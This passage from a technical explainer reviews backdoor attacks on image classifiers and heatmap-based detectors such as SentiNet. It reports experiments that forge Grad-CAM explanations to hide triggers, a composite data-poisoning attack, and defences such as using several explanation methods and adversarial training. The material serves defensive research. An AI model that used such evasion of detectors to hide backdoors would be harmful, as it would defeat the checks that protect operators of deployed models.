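Detectors that don't use explanations have also done badly. Carlini and Wagner used informed attacks to defeat all ten detectors they re-tested, and few later detectors have held up much better. STRIP is the fairest comparison with SentiNet because it is designed to detect the same kind of backdoor without a heatmap. An attacker who controls training can defeat it too, so much of SentiNet's failure may come from the attacker's control over the model. No experiment has yet compared how much effort equally well-informed attackers need to defeat the two kinds of detector.

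Testing without the heatmap would also take far more computation. Suppose a defender tested every 32-by-32-pixel block in a 224-by-224-pixel image, moving 16 pixels at a time. Pasting each of the 169 blocks onto 100 clean images would take 16,900 runs of the model, not counting any noise controls. With a heatmap, SentiNet needs a few hundred. A detector that relies on a single, known explanation method to choose which regions to test is clearly fragile, but the defender could use more than one method.

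### Comparing several explanation methods

A backdoor that works against Grad-CAM may not work against other explanation methods. Noppel trained models to produce a square-shaped heatmap under one method when the trigger is present, then explained the same images with two others, gradient saliency and Relevance-CAM. Relevance-CAM resembles Grad-CAM but weights the feature maps by passing the output score back through the network layer by layer. The table gives the heatmaps' average squared difference from the square, so a low number means a successful forgery.

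| Method the attacker targeted | Gradient saliency | Grad-CAM | Relevance-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.120 | 1.517 | 1.613 |
| Grad-CAM | 2.315 | 0.043 | 0.350 |
| Relevance-CAM | 2.310 | 0.581 | 0.057 |
| All three | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

The forgeries transferred to some extent between Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM, which are similar, and hardly at all between either of them and gradient saliency. A defender could therefore run several methods and raise an alarm when they disagree, or pick one at random after receiving the model. (Transfer is not always this poor. Subramanya and colleagues report that patches tuned against Grad-CAM also deceived a method that covers small parts of the image in turn and measures how the output changes.)

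The last row shows how an attacker can respond. One model forged all three explanations at once, and a version that also changed the class succeeded every time. These joint models reportedly reach up to 96% accuracy on clean images, above the original's 91.9%, so some of the figures may come from a small sample. Noppel argues that an attacker can't know which methods a defender will use and probably can't prepare for all of them. This protection depends on keeping the choice of methods secret, but the defender can choose after receiving the model, when the supplier can no longer retrain it.

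Using several explanation methods multiplies the computation needed for each image. It could also cause false alarms, since the methods' explanations differ for unmodified models too. In one test, the trigger's sharp edges already showed up in some explanations from an unmodified model, while Grad-CAM's explanation barely changed. The transfer experiment doesn't measure how often the methods would disagree enough on an unmodified model to raise an alarm, and a defender would need that number before using disagreement as a detector.

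Explanation methods that don't use the model's internals can be fooled too. LIME alters an input many times, records the model's scores and fits a simple linear formula to them. An attacker can change those scores without changing the predicted class. For example, a model that scores "dog" 0.6 and "cat" 0.4 predicts the same class as one that scores them 0.9 and 0.1, so an accuracy test doesn't distinguish the two models, but LIME's explanations of them may differ. Noppel summarises joint work that attacked LIME and SHAP this way, in one version just by adding samples to the training data.

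Adding noise did not help much either. Noppel added random noise to incoming images to try to spoil the trigger. The model's accuracy on clean images began to fall at a quarter of a standard deviation of noise, but the backdoor kept working until the noise was about ten times as strong. Averaging gradient explanations over 50 noisy copies of an image made the forged explanations slightly less exact, but took 50 times as much computation. When the attacker prepared for this averaging, the advantage disappeared.

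### Attackers who only poison the data

Many operators train their own models but collect data from outside. Noppel describes a composite attack for this situation. The attacker plants an ordinary backdoor by contributing poisoned examples, without controlling the training. After training, the attacker puts the trigger on an image and faintly changes the rest of the picture, which restores an innocent heatmap. The attacker can choose a different false explanation for every image.

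On CIFAR-10, the composite attack produced the chosen class almost every time, with changes of at most 8 out of 255 in each colour value. When the attack was designed to preserve the clean image's Grad-CAM heatmap, the mean squared difference from that heatmap was 0.001, compared with 0.124 for the same backdoor without the small changes.

Moving the heatmap completely away from the trigger was harder. Noppel measured how much of the trigger stayed inside the highlighted region when the attacker tried to push the heatmap into the opposite corner. When the region included everything above 10% of the heatmap's maximum, it contained 100% of the trigger for an undisguised backdoor, 39% for the composite attack and none for a model whose trainer had built in the disguise. With a 30% threshold, the figures were 100%, 15% and zero. SentiNet uses a threshold between these two, so it might sometimes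 cut out enough of the composite attack's trigger to notice it.

Forging an explanation is difficult partly because the attacker has to leave the trigger unaltered, or the backdoor may stop working. Noppel found that explanations are hardest to forge where the pixels can't change, so the attacker has the least control over the part of the heatmap that a detector should check.

Making the faint changes also requires knowing the model's weights. When Noppel tried the finished images on two other models with the same backdoor, the trigger still changed the class at least 99.8% of the time, but the heatmaps were no longer forged. An operator who trains a model privately may therefore still benefit from SentiNet even if some of the data is poisoned. Secrecy helped the defender more here than in Carlini and Wagner's tests with copied detectors, although an attacker might do better by working against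 several copies at once.

### What a robust explanation would have to do

Researchers often call an explanation robust if similar inputs get similar explanations. If $h$ is the explanation and $d$ a measure of difference, one can test this by averaging the effect of an attack that turns $x$ into $x'$:

$$\text{vulnerability} = \mathbb{E}\big[d\big(h(x'),h(x)\big)\big]$$

A low vulnerability is good for a doctor who reads the explanation of a correct diagnosis, because a little noise in the scan shouldn't change the reasons. It can be bad for a detector, which needs the explanation to stay the same when the answer stays the same and to change when an attack changes the answer. If an attack makes the model label a dog an "automobile" without changing the heatmap, the vulnerability is zero, which is what the attacker wants.

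A model can also achieve a low value by giving every image the same heatmap. Noppel points out that earlier evaluations overlooked this, and adds a second measurement, which compares the defended model's explanations with those of the original model $h_0$ on clean images:

$$\text{fidelity} = \mathbb{E}\big[d\big(h_0(x),h(x)\big)\big]$$

Despite the name, a lower value is better. The constant heatmap would score badly. But this measurement assumes the original explanations were correct, so it can't show that they were.

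### Training against forged explanations

Adversarial training is the most thorough countermeasure that Noppel tested. The defender repeatedly attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answers on the attacked inputs. The explanation-aware version also attacks the explanations and teaches the model to give the same explanations that the original model gave for the clean images.

Noppel compared three established adversarial training methods with explanation-aware versions of each, using CIFAR-10 images and Grad-CAM explanations. Every attacker had full access to the defended model and tuned the attack to it. Under attacks designed to change the class without regard to the explanation, the undefended models classified no images correctly. Most of the adversarially trained models classified more than 40% correctly, and the weakest, one of the explanation-aware versions, about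 33%. Two lighter defences, which train on random or specially shaped changes instead of real attacks, stayed below 10%.

The ordinary and explanation-aware versions did about equally well against attacks that change the class and keep the original heatmap, the attacks that matter most to a detector. This makes sense because a disguised attack still has to change the model's answer, so a model that resists that change also resists the disguised attack. The ordinary versions took 91 to 96 seconds to train, and the explanation-aware ones took 589 to 607. An operator who worries only about disguised attacks could therefore save about five-sixths of the computing time by using an ordinary version. The extra training time is easier to justify when people rely on the explanations of correct answers.

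Even so, more than half of the attacks on most of these models succeeded, and adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. These defences address attackers who alter the input of an honestly trained model, so they don't directly protect against the supplier in the SentiNet re-test, who does the training. A customer could retrain the delivered model, but would be starting from the supplier's weights and trying to preserve the supplier's explanations.
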